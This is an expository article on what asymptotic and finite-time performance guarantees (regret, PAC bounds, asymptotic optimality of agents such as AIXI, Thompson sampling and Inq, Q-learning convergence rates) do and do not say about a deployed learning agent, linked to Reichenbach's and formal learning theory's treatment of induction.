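# Asymptotic and finite-time guarantees for learning agents, and what they say about a deployed agent

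## What a performance guarantee for a learning agent says

In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, a performance guarantee is a theorem about how well such a program will do in a world it does not know in advance. In 1933 William R. Thompson published an article on medical trials that would move patients towards the better drug while the trial was still running. Such trials must balance trying things to learn about them against using what has already been learned, a trade-off that is still central to the field. A limit guarantee is a proof that the program will do as well as anything could, given enough time, but it does not specify how long this will take. A finite-time bound is an explicit formula that caps the program's losses after any given number of steps.

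### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent is a program, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives the examples of a robot that reads its sensors and sends commands to its motors, and a system that reads a patient's vital signs and picks a treatment. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on everything it has seen so far. "Always pull the left lever" is a policy, and so is a whole learning algorithm, because it also uses the history to choose the next action.

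One of the simplest useful environments for a learning agent is a pair of slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.5 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.6; otherwise they pay nothing. The agent pulls one lever per step and knows neither the odds nor which machine is better. Researchers call this a bandit problem. It is simple because the agent's choices don't affect what the machines will pay later.

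Most environments lack that property, and the standard model for them is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions, with the next state and the reward depending only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a workshop machine is either sound or worn. Running it while sound earns 1 and has a 10% chance of leaving it worn. Running it while worn earns 0.3. Servicing it earns nothing and makes it sound again. An agent that services the machine whenever it wears out earns 10 every 11 steps on average, or about 0.91 a step. An agent that always takes the better immediate reward never services it and ends up earning 0.3 a step.

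Someone also has to decide how far ahead to count reward. One way is to fix a horizon T, say 1,000 pulls, and add up the reward until then. The other is to choose a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and give a reward k steps away the weight γ^k. The discount horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead have much effect on the total, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The choice can change which policy is best. In the workshop, servicing a worn machine is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.31. Below that, the policy that maximizes discounted reward leaves the machine worn for ever.

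### Regret

Regret is the reward that the best policy would have earned in the same environment minus the reward that the agent earned. With the two slot machines, the best policy is to pull the 0.6 lever every time, so each pull of the 0.5 lever adds 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the regret on average. After 1,000 pulls, an agent that always pulls the 0.5 lever has a cumulative regret of 100, or 0.1 per step, and an agent that alternates between the levers has a cumulative regret of 50.

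No agent's regret can exceed 100 over those 1,000 pulls, so a theorem that caps it at 150 is true but useless. A bound like this, no better than what holds for every agent, is called vacuous.

An agent can have low regret and still lose money, because regret only measures how far it falls short of the best arm. If each pull costs 1 and the best arm returns 0.6 on average, an agent with zero regret loses an average of 0.4 a pull.

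### Four questions to ask

To interpret any performance guarantee, a reader needs to know which environments it covers, by when it holds, whether it holds with a given probability or only on average, and what alternative the agent is compared with.

The set of possible worlds for which a guarantee holds is its environment class. For the slot machines, a natural class is every pair of machines that pay 0 or 1 at fixed odds; a machine whose odds drift during the day lies outside it. If the true environment belongs to the class, the setting is realizable. If it does not, regret can grow much faster than the guarantee allows. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies KL-UCB, an algorithm whose expected regret over its own class grows in proportion to log T, the slowest long-run rate possible. In the version designed for rewards with bell-curve noise of a known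 size, expected regret can grow as a power of T when the better arm is noisier than assumed. With enough extra noise, that power comes arbitrarily close to 1. A power of 1 would mean that the agent keeps losing at a constant rate.

Guarantees often don't specify when they begin to hold. Much of the theory requires only consistency, which means that in every environment of the class, regret eventually grows more slowly than every positive power of T. As *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, consistency doesn't limit the burn-in, the number of steps before the bound begins to hold. The lower bound on regret is also asymptotic, and the regret of Thompson's 1933 method is below it even at large horizons. Some theorems also let the designer use a different policy for each horizon, which is weaker than guaranteeing that one policy does well at all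 of them.

An agent's expected regret can be far from its regret in any single run. For example, an agent that pulls each lever five times and then sticks permanently with whichever paid more, tossing a coin if they tie, settles on the worse lever about 38% of the time. Over 1,000 pulls, its regret is 0.5 if it chose the better lever and 99.5 if it chose the worse one, so its expected regret is about 38.

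Much better algorithms have a milder form of the same problem. Fan and Glynn proved that when an algorithm has the best possible long-run expected regret, the chance of a regret above x shrinks only about as fast as 1/x, up to regrets proportional to T. A very large regret most likely arises as in the example, when the better arm happens to pay badly in its first few pulls and the algorithm then rarely returns to it. The result requires a technical condition that essentially all continuous rewards meet. Rewards of only 0 or 1 are not continuous, and large regrets are rarer where the condition fails.

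One remedy is to include the probability in the guarantee. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee fixes a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε short of optimal stays below a stated cap, called the sample complexity. At ε = 0.2, an agent could pull the 0.5 lever forever and still meet the guarantee, since it falls short by only 0.1. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out more generally in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a PAC algorithm may be ε/2 short of optimal every time.

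A guarantee compares the agent's performance with some alternative. Regret uses the most demanding one, which is following the best policy in the same environment from the start. A hospital may care more about a comparison with current practice, and Steier wants evidence that a policy learned from patient records improves on the status quo before anyone deploys it. A third option is the best the agent can still do from its current state, which leaves out earlier mistakes it cannot undo. By that standard, an agent that has broken the workshop machine beyond repair is acting optimally if it does the best it can from then on.

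### Four guarantees for the two slot machines

Here are four things a theorem might establish about the slot-machine agent, in rising order of how much they pin down:

1. The agent eventually plays the better machine.
2. Its regret grows more slowly than time, so that regret divided by T tends to zero.
3. Its regret after T pulls is at most C log T, for some unspecified constant C.
4. Its regret after 1,000 pulls is at most 30.

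"Eventually" is very loose. An agent that pulls the 0.5 lever a million times before it starts to learn satisfies it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that any finite number of steps is irrelevant to limit guarantees for very general environments, and that "the agent can be arbitrarily lazy". *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) compares two exact versions of "eventually", both of which allow infinitely many bad mistakes. In one, the probability of a bad mistake shrinks to zero. In the other, the share of time spent on bad mistakes shrinks to zero.

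For the slot machines, the share of bad pulls vanishes exactly when regret grows more slowly than time, because regret counts the bad pulls. The two are not equivalent in worlds where the agent can make mistakes it cannot undo. An agent there can act optimally for its situation from some point on and still fall further behind the best policy at every step because of a mistake it made on the first day.

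An agent whose regret grows slowly does not necessarily settle on the better lever, for a reason that Dann and colleagues explain. Suppose the agent gives up the 0.5 lever for good after a limited number of pulls. In a second world where that lever pays 0.7, its first few payouts may, with positive probability, look the same as before. The agent then gives it up again, so its expected regret in that world grows in proportion to time. An agent that does well on average in both worlds has to keep returning to the worse lever forever, but less and less often.

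The formula C log T, where log is the natural logarithm, gives the shape of the curve but not its height. If C is 10, the cap at 1,000 pulls is 69, which is below the worst possible total of 100. If C is 1,000, the cap at 1,000 pulls is 6,900, and for these machines it stays above the worst possible total until about pull 117,000. Someone who knows only that some C exists cannot tell which case they are in.

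A numerical cap on expected regret at 1,000 pulls has no such gap. A cap of 30 rules out the agent that always pulls the wrong lever and the one that alternates. It covers nothing after pull 1,000, so it does not imply the long-run guarantees. For example, the agent that commits after ten pulls has a definite expected regret of 38 at 1,000 pulls, but it fails all the long-run guarantees because its expected regret keeps growing by 0.038 a pull for ever.

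### One date for every world, or a date for each

Changing the word order of a guarantee can greatly change its meaning. "For every environment there is a time by which the agent has found the better machine" is a pointwise guarantee, in which the time can depend on the environment. "There is a time by which, in every environment, the agent has found the better machine" is a uniform guarantee, in which the same time applies to all environments.

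If two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, an agent needs about 130 pulls of each to rank them correctly with 95% probability. For 0.5 and 0.51 it needs about 13,500 of each, and for 0.5 and 0.501 about 1.35 million. Every pair of unequal machines has such a number, but no single number works for all pairs, because the gap between the machines can always be smaller. So the pointwise guarantee is true and the uniform one is false, and an owner who does not know the gap cannot use the pointwise guarantee to work out how long the agent will need. Some weaker goals do have uniform guarantees. Confusing two machines with nearly equal odds loses little reward per pull, so there is a single time by which a good agent's average regret per pull is below 0.05 for every pair.

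*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies pointwise ("universal") guarantees for classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort things into two kinds. Under such a guarantee, the error after n examples is at most C·R(cn), where R is a rate and the constants C and c may depend on the source of the data. Even if nothing restricts the rule that produces the labels, there is a learner whose error goes to zero for every source. But for any learner and any rate that goes to zero, however slowly, there is a source for which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many values of n, so the learner cannot predict how fast its error will fall.

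Bousquet and colleagues nonetheless make a reasonable case for pointwise guarantees. A uniform bound has to cover the worst source at each n, which may change as n grows, whereas a real learner faces one fixed source. Some problems can be learned exponentially fast from every source even though no uniform guarantee exists for them. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theory to data that none of the available classifiers fits perfectly. The best uniform rate there is 1/√n, but with a finite set of classifiers the pointwise rate is still exponential.

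This defence works well for someone who can plot the learning curve as the data come in. It is less help to someone who has to decide beforehand, because the constants depend on facts that person does not know.

### Switching an agent on once

Steier describes regret as a measure for settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable and the agent will run for a long time. A clinical trial cannot keep giving patients a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while the algorithm converges, and a self-driving car's controller has to work from the start. Dann and colleagues also object that because regret is a total, a few severe complications can count the same as many minor side effects.

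*Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that regret bounds and PAC bounds both allow an agent to follow an arbitrarily bad policy at any given finite time. It proposes a cap on the shortfall at every step that tightens over time. Some algorithms achieve this, but none of them can also keep expected regret growing more slowly than time in every environment, and the cap cannot tighten faster than about 1/√t. One of the paper's algorithms discards levers as evidence builds up. For two levers at 95% confidence, with the formula's unspecified constant set to 1, its cap is about 2.7 on the first pull. That rules out nothing, because no lever can be more than 1 worse than another. The cap drops below 0.1, and so rules out the 0.5 lever, only after some 2,300 pulls.

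A person about to deploy a learning agent has one environment, which may not belong to any class that a theorem covers, and gets one run, in which the first step may matter more than the next thousand. How much can they predict about that run from a theorem alone, if it shows only that the agent will eventually do well, that its regret grows slowly, or that its regret stays below some formula or number?

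## Guarantees in the limit and the bad start they allow

An asymptotic guarantee, which sets no deadline for good performance, can cover many more environments than a finite-time one. The widest class in common use is all computable environments, those whose responses a computer program could generate. It includes the slot machines, the workshop, any chess opponent that a program could imitate, and worlds whose rules change without warning after a billion steps. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that this is the largest class of interest if physics is computable.

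### Strong and weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter measure an agent's prospects by its value, a discounted average of the rewards still to come. With a discount factor γ, the value of policy π in environment μ after history h is

V^π_μ(h) = (1−γ) × the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after, and so on. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the factor 1−γ keeps the value in the same range, so a steady reward of 0.6 has value 0.6. V*_μ(h) is the highest value that any policy could obtain from the same point, so losses that the agent can no longer undo do not count against it. Writing h_t for the history that the agent has itself produced by step t, a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment μ of the class,

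V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

and weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall vanishes:

(1/n) × Σ_{t=1…n} [V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t)] → 0 as n → ∞.

Suppose an agent plays the 0.6 slot machine except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it plays the 0.5 machine. At γ = 0.99 its shortfall is at least 0.001 at each of those steps, so it is not strongly optimal. But it makes only ten such pulls in the first 1,000 steps, and its average shortfall goes to zero, so it is weakly optimal on these machines.

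### Why a fixed rule fails

Lattimore and Hutter's negative results concern deterministic computable environments. The first is that no policy is strongly optimal in all of them under any computable discount.

The proof takes an arbitrary policy and constructs a world in which that policy is not strongly optimal. It starts with a world in which the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal policy's value must get close to 1/2 in this world and stay there. At γ = 0.99, starting a run of 29 downs cuts the value to at most 0.5 × 0.99^29, or about 0.374, so the policy can start such a run only finitely often. Let T be a step after which it never starts one again.

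Suppose a second world is identical until step T. From then on, the 29th down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down. The policy never plays 29 downs in a row after T, so it receives the same rewards as in the plain world and its value stays at most 0.5. Always pressing down would earn 0 for 28 steps and 1 at every step after that, for a value of 0.99^28, or about 0.755. The policy therefore falls short by more than 1/4 at every step from T onwards. To be strongly optimal, the policy had to stop checking, so it never discovers that the world has changed.

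The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. An environment can run a copy of the policy, work out its next action and give a reward of 1 for any other action. The policy then earns 0 at every step, although a reward of 1 was always available. Lattimore and Hutter point out that this environment is about as complex as the policy and that real environments are not generally adversarial, though one that contains another learning agent might be.

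Their third result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it gives step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), half of the total weight from step t onward lies beyond step 2t, so at step 1,000 it looks about 1,000 steps ahead, and at step one million about a million. To find out whether a long run of downs leads to higher reward, it would have to play down from step t to step 2t, which lowers its reward on a fixed share of all its steps so far. It cannot do this repeatedly and keep a good average. If it stops, it does badly in a world that rewards exactly such a run, so no policy is weakly optimal under this discount.

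AIXI fails in a similar way. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010. The proof in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, uses a world where staying put gives a reward of 1/2 and the other action leads into a corridor with no reward, which is longer the later the agent enters it. AIXI's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate over time, so if it entered the corridor infinitely often, it would eventually choose a course that it expected to be worth almost nothing. But it never gives the true world less than its initial weight w, and staying put in that world is worth 1/2, so it always expects at least w/2 from the best course.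 It must therefore stop entering the corridor at some step. In a second world, the other action starts giving a reward of 1 just after that step. AIXI never tries it again, so it falls short of the optimum by 1/2 for ever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

The result holds for every prior over the class. Extra exploration is the usual remedy, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling for this.

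### How random exploration gets round the proof

Leike's thesis emphasizes that the impossibility of strong optimality holds only for deterministic policies. The proof relies on a step T, fixed in advance, after which the agent never tries a long run again. A randomized agent need not have such a step. Its chance of exploring can shrink to zero, so that the expected loss from exploring vanishes, while it still explores infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of exploring with probability 1/t at step t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite limit, so the exploration never ends.

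That schedule would still miss the payoff for 29 downs. The chance of exploring at 29 steps in a row is about 1/t^29, and these chances have a finite sum, so the agent almost surely makes only finitely many such runs. Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent, which works for geometric discounting, explores in bursts instead. At step t it starts a burst with probability 1/t, and for about log t steps it chooses its actions by coin toss. The rest of the time it goes down a list of environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen.

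The guarantee holds, but the agent can take absurdly long to meet it. Suppose that 29 downs in a row unlock the reward of 1 from the start, and that the plain world comes earlier on the agent's list. The agent then has to toss 29 downs in a row within a burst. The expected number of such runs by step n is about (log n)²/2^30, which stays below 1 until n has about 14,000 digits.

Thompson sampling does the same job in worlds that involve chance. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for about one horizon, and then draws again. The true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter prove that the expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of a countable class,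 whatever the discount function. This property is called optimality in mean. The 2016 proof leaves open whether the agent is also weakly optimal, though later papers often describe it that way. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, because it commits to each plan for a whole horizon. In the paper's counterexample, the agent's value falls below the best by at least (γ − γ²)/2 infinitely often, which is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99.

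Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq (for "inquisitive"), avoids these dips by deciding afresh at every step whether to go on exploring. It considers expeditions, plans for the next m steps that would teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. At each step it follows a given m-step expedition with probability

min{1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant and the information gain measures how much the expedition would change the agent's beliefs. There is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration dies away. But if 29 downs really would unlock a reward, the agent always gives that possibility some weight, and trying the run keeps a positive expected gain until the agent has done it. With probability 1 it gets there, and Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments as long as its horizon does not keep growing.

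The formula again allows a very long wait. At any step, the agent has at most a 1 in 25,230 chance of choosing a given 29-step expedition, so its chance of completing that expedition by choosing it at every step is at most about 1 in 10^127. The overall chance of completing it could be higher, because other expeditions may include the same moves.

Inq is not computable either. According to *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, a small change to Lattimore and Hutter's argument shows that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal across all computable environments. It is not known whether an agent whose horizon keeps growing could be strongly optimal, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter tentatively suspect not.

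The newest result of this kind is in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026). The agent predicts its own future rewards directly, without modelling the world, and explores forever at a small constant rate. Its shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance ε the designer picks, provided the predictors it considers include the correct one for its own behaviour. No deterministic policy can achieve this for ε below 1/4, the gap in the up-and-down proof.

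### A million wasted steps

A short proof shows why limit guarantees ignore any finite number of early steps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that a single policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones, and that any other finite number could replace 100.

If an agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments, with geometric discounting, then so is a second agent that acts arbitrarily for N steps, wipes its memory and runs the first agent from scratch. After those N steps, the rest of the world is itself a computable environment, because a program can generate it by running the original world's program with the N steps of history written in. The first agent's guarantee covers that environment, so the second agent's shortfall also goes to zero. The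 same is true of weak optimality, because N bad steps add at most N/n to the average shortfall over n steps, and N/n vanishes as n grows. This holds for every N, so an agent that idles for a trillion steps has the same guarantee as one that starts learning at once.

Regret includes what the agent lost at the start, so a guarantee that regret grows more slowly than time can hold after a bad start only if the agent can recover. On the slot machines it can, because N wasted pulls add at most 0.1N to regret and leave the machines unchanged. If the first agent's regret after T pulls is R(T), the second agent's is at most 0.1N + R(T−N), which grows more slowly than time if R does. Even a bound of C log T still holds if C is unspecified, because a million wasted pulls add 100,000 to regret, and adding 7,300 to C covers that at every T. A guarantee that regret is at most 30 after 1,000 pulls would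 rule out the second agent.

Leike's thesis gives a general result for worlds where an agent can recover from a bad start, meaning that the value still available after the worst possible start approaches the value available after the best one. In those worlds, with a suitable discount function, the regret of any agent that is optimal in mean grows more slowly than time. The recoverability condition is hard to meet with a constant γ, because the agent's horizon never lengthens to give it more time to make up for a mistake.

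Admittedly, nobody would build an agent that idles on purpose, and Lattimore and Hutter concede that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour". Thompson sampling and Inq may start well, but the word "optimal" in the theorem gives no reason to expect it, so any reassurance about the first million steps has to come from somewhere else.

### Why no single rate covers every computable world

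No proof can give a single time by which these guarantees take effect in every world in the class. Suppose that at each step one of two levers gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An arbitrary list determines which lever gives the reward for the first N steps, and after that it is always the left one. Every such world is computable, because a program can store the list.

Suppose a list of N coin tosses decides which of two levers is right at each of the first N steps, and the left lever is right from then on. Averaged over all possible lists, any agent picks the wrong lever on half of those steps, so on at least one list its expected regret after N steps is N/2 or more. For N = 1,000, its expected regret in some computable world is at least 500 by step 1,000. After step N, an agent with a limit guarantee will learn to pull the left lever. But N can be arbitrarily large, so no formula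 that grows more slowly than time can bound an agent's regret in every world at every step.

Pointwise bounds can still exist. Leike's thesis cites a finite-time bound for pure prediction of a yes-or-no sequence that a program generates. An ideal Bayesian predictor makes at most as many mistakes as there are bits in the shortest program that generates the sequence, which explains why simple worlds are quick to learn. A list of 1,000 coin tosses needs a program of about 1,000 bits, so the bound permits about 1,000 mistakes. To use the bound, an owner would need to know how long a program the real world requires, and no algorithm can compute that in general.

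### Q-learning and the step size 1/n

Ordinary algorithms can also perform badly for a very long time at the start, even in tiny worlds. Q-learning, a standard method for Markov decision processes, keeps an estimate Q of the total discounted reward each action will lead to in each state. (The total has no factor of 1−γ, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 1/(1−γ).) After each step, it moves the estimate a fraction α, the step size, towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. A theorem from 1992 shows that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably.

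A natural choice for the nth update is α = 1/n, which makes each estimate the plain average of its targets so far. Consider a world with one state, one action and no reward. The true value is 0. If the estimate starts at 1, each update gives

Q_n = (1 − 1/n) Q_{n−1} + (1/n) γ Q_{n−1} = (1 − (1−γ)/n) Q_{n−1}.

After n updates, the error is the product of the factors 1 − (1−γ)/k for k from 1 to n. The logarithm of each factor is close to −(1−γ)/k, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is close to log n, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 that is n^−0.01. The error falls tenfold when n^0.01 reaches 10, which takes about 10^100 updates. More than half of the original error would remain even after a billion updates a second since the Big Bang.

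The estimate falls slowly because the target moves with it. Each new target is only 1% below the current estimate, and the nth update closes only 1/n of that gap.

Starting the estimate at 0 would solve the problem in this world but cause it in a world where the single action gives a reward of 1 every time. The true value there is 100, and the error of an estimate that starts at 0 shrinks at the same rate as before, so after a million updates the estimate is about 13. An agent that used it to choose between entering that world and taking a single reward of 50 would take the 50, and would keep making that mistake until the estimate had been updated about 10^30 times.

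Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that this is a general feature of the 1/n step size. The time to converge grows exponentially with the discount horizon 1/(1−γ), and they give a simple example where it does, so no better analysis could remove the exponential. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, had earlier derived an error rate of 1/t^(R(1−γ)) for long horizons, where R is the visit frequency of the least-visited state-action pair divided by that of the most-visited. If the agent tries one action a tenth as often as another, R is at most 0.1, and at γ = 0.99 a tenfold reduction in that formula takes at least 10^1000 steps.

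The cure is to take larger steps. With a step size of 1/n^ω, for ω between 1/2 and 1, Even-Dar and Mansour showed that the time to converge grows only polynomially with the horizon. In the one-state world with ω = 0.6, the tenfold reduction takes about 83,000 updates. A further option is the rescaled step size 1/(1 + (1−γ)n), a form that *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses for Q-learning in general. In the one-state world the update factors then cancel in sequence, and the error after n updates is exactly

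1/(1 + (1−γ)n).

At γ = 0.99, the error falls tenfold in 900 updates. A constant step size of 1 would be even faster here, taking 230 updates, but the estimate would never settle if the rewards were noisy.

The convergence theorem requires only that the step sizes sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum. The schedules 1/n, 1/n^0.6 and 1/(1 + (1−γ)n) all meet that condition, so the theorem covers both the version that needs 900 updates and the version that needs 10^100.

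## The short-run problem in the philosophy of induction

Philosophers were arguing about limit guarantees long before anyone built a learning agent. They started from a question David Hume published in 1739 about what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Hume argued that logic cannot answer it, because there is no contradiction in nature changing its course tomorrow, and that experience cannot either, because an argument from past success already assumes that the past is a guide to the future. In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach accepted this argument but still defended induction, using a guarantee about the limit. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces the idea that convergence should count when we judge a method to Charles Peirce in the late 19th century, and describes it as nearly lost in philosophy today, although prominent in statistics and machine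 learning.

### Reichenbach's wager

Suppose a slot machine has paid 600 times in 1,000 pulls. Reichenbach's rule, known as the straight rule, is to bet that the long-run frequency of payouts is 0.6, and to replace that bet with the new observed frequency after every further pull. He thought the aim of induction was to find such long-run frequencies. The observed frequency has the limit p if, for any margin, however small, it eventually stays within that margin of p. So if the limit exists, the straight rule is certain to get as close to it as anyone likes and stay there, and if it doesn't exist, no method can find it.

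The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives two of Reichenbach's analogies. A physician who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that it will if anything will, has reason enough to operate. A man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea may as well cast his net. Marc Lange objected that the second case assumes casting the net has no drawbacks. Someone who would be badly harmed by a wrong forecast may do better to make none.

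Reichenbach also considered a series that settles down too late for anyone to live to see it. He replied that, for practical purposes, such a series is no worse than one with no limit, and since nobody knows which kind of series they face, the bet is still worth making. This is a reason to bet, but it doesn't show how far off the bet may be after 1,000 pulls. Reichenbach conceded this by calling the estimate a "blind" posit, meaning the best available bet, but one whose quality is unknown.

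### Rules that agree only in the end

Reichenbach saw that many other rules reach the same limit, because adding a correction to the observed frequency doesn't change the limit if the correction shrinks to zero. One such rule estimates one minus the observed frequency for the first million pulls, and the observed frequency after that. Suppose an agent has pulled each of the two slot machines 1,000 times, with 500 payouts from one and 600 from the other. The straight rule gives 0.5 and 0.6. The other rule gives 0.5 and 0.4, so an agent that uses it will choose the worse machine, even though both rules converge to the right answer.

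For any number between 0 and 1, some convergent rule gives that number as its estimate at pull 1,000. Requiring a rule to converge therefore doesn't rule out any estimate from a finite sample. Similarly, an agent can waste a million steps and still satisfy a guarantee about its behavior in the limit.

The rivals need not be as contrived as this. In 1952 Rudolf Carnap described a whole continuum of rules. For an event with two possible outcomes, they estimate the frequency after m successes in n trials as

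(m + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where λ works like a number of imaginary trials, half of them successes. The straight rule has λ = 0, and λ = 2 gives a rule that goes back to Laplace. With λ = 1,000,000, the estimate after 600 payouts in 1,000 pulls is 0.5001. If the machine keeps paying 60% of the time, the estimate is still only 0.591 after ten million pulls. Every finite λ gets there eventually.

Reichenbach gave two reasons for preferring the straight rule. The first was its "descriptive simplicity", which makes it easier to handle. By his own account, this is a matter of convenience, like the choice between metres and yards, and has no bearing on truth. The second was that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, since a badly chosen correction may delay convergence. But a correction may also help. After a single pull of the 0.6 machine, the straight rule estimates either 0 or 1, with an average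 squared error of 0.24. Laplace's rule estimates 1/3 or 2/3, with an average squared error of 0.03. The straight rule does better only on machines that pay almost always or almost never. Reichenbach thought the choice mattered little, because all the rules converge to the same value if continued for long enough.

Wesley Salmon, Reichenbach's former student, thought the short-run problem was very important. His paper *The short run* (1955) starts from Peirce's puzzle about why long-run probabilities should matter to someone making a practical decision, and remarks that the problem had received surprisingly little attention. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), Salmon tried to eliminate the rivals to Reichenbach's rule with two further requirements. The estimated frequencies of all the possible outcomes must add up to 1, and an estimate must not depend on the vocabulary that describes the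 outcomes.

The second requirement rules out Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary trial for each kind of outcome. After one pull that pays, the rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next pull pays. Splitting "pays nothing" into "pays nothing with the light on" and "pays nothing with the light off" makes three kinds of outcome and lowers the estimate to 1/2, although the machine has not changed.

Other rivals meet these conditions, such as a rule that uses only the first thousandth of the pulls so far, rounded up. Its estimates add up to 1, are the same in every vocabulary, and converge to the limit if there is one. But after 1,000 pulls they rest on a single pull, so each estimate is 0 or 1. In his 1965 reply, *Salmon's Vindication*, Hacking found Salmon's conclusion "so remarkable that it may be worth recording some difficulties". Decades later, in *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*,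 Salmon acknowledged that Reichenbach's arguments had not persuaded most philosophers, but still thought the problem genuine and important.

### Being right without knowing it

*Reichenbach, induction, and discovery* (Kelly, 1991) presents formal learning theory as the successor to Reichenbach's programme, with added tools from logic and computer science. The theory's central notion, identification in the limit, comes from papers by Hilary Putnam in 1965 and E. Mark Gold in 1967. Gold wanted to know how a learner could work out the grammar of a language from examples. The learner receives data one item at a time and names a hypothesis after each. It identifies the truth in the limit if, in every world that the background assumptions allow, it eventually names the true hypothesis and never changes its answer again.

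In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised June 2026), a bird-watcher knows that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. No finite number of sightings can refute either hypothesis, because the black swans seen so far might be the exceptions, and so might the white ones. But she can eventually settle on the true hypothesis if she starts with either one and switches whenever more than 70% of the swans seen so far have the other colour.

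Suppose the watcher starts with "black", the first 1,000 swans are black, and every swan after that is white. The white share passes 70% at the 2,334th white swan, so the watcher switches to "white" and is right from then on. But the watcher can't know this, because the sightings so far would be the same if the next 10,000 swans were going to be black. William James made a similar point when he wrote that no bell tolls in us to tell us for certain when we have reached the truth.

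Identification in the limit is thus a pointwise guarantee, with an unknown time of convergence that differs between worlds. It does give an argument against refusing to generalize, since someone who won't say "all ravens are black" until they have seen every raven will never give the right answer if all ravens are black. But a learner who insists that a white raven exists until they have seen a million black ones, and then switches, also identifies the truth. Salmon's complaint applies here too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that convergence alone is compatible with "any crazy behaviour in the short run".

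### Counting changes of mind

Kevin Kelly and other learning theorists replied by adding a second aim, to reach the truth with as few changes of answer as possible. They often illustrate it with a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. Suppose that emeralds, examined one by one, are either all green, or green up to some point and blue from then on. A learner that says "all green" until a blue emerald turns up changes its answer at most once. Another learner says "blue from the third one on" after seeing one green emerald. If the emeralds stay green, it must eventually switch to "all green", or it would never reach the truth if they all are. If a blue one then appears, it must change again, making two changes where one would have been enough.

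The example illustrates a general theorem. If there is a limit to how many changes of answer a problem requires, a learner keeps its worst-case number of changes as low as possible only if every definite answer it gives is the simplest one that fits the data. Simplicity here is defined by which hypotheses the evidence could conclusively establish, so it does not depend on vocabulary. On this basis the encyclopedia article claims that the second aim turns a theory with no short-run advice into one that offers "a complete prescription".

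That seems too strong, because the theorem also lets a learner decline to answer. A learner that says "no opinion yet" through a million green emeralds, and then says "all green", has the same worst-case number of changes as one that says "all green" at once. Counting changes limits which answers a learner may give, but not how long it may wait to give them. The article describes a trade-off between stable belief and settling quickly on the truth. A weaker standard, which Konstantin Genin and Kelly proposed in 2015, counts only changes from a true answer to a false one. By that standard a learner may forecast a million times in a row that the next emerald will be blue, because each change replaces one false answer with another.

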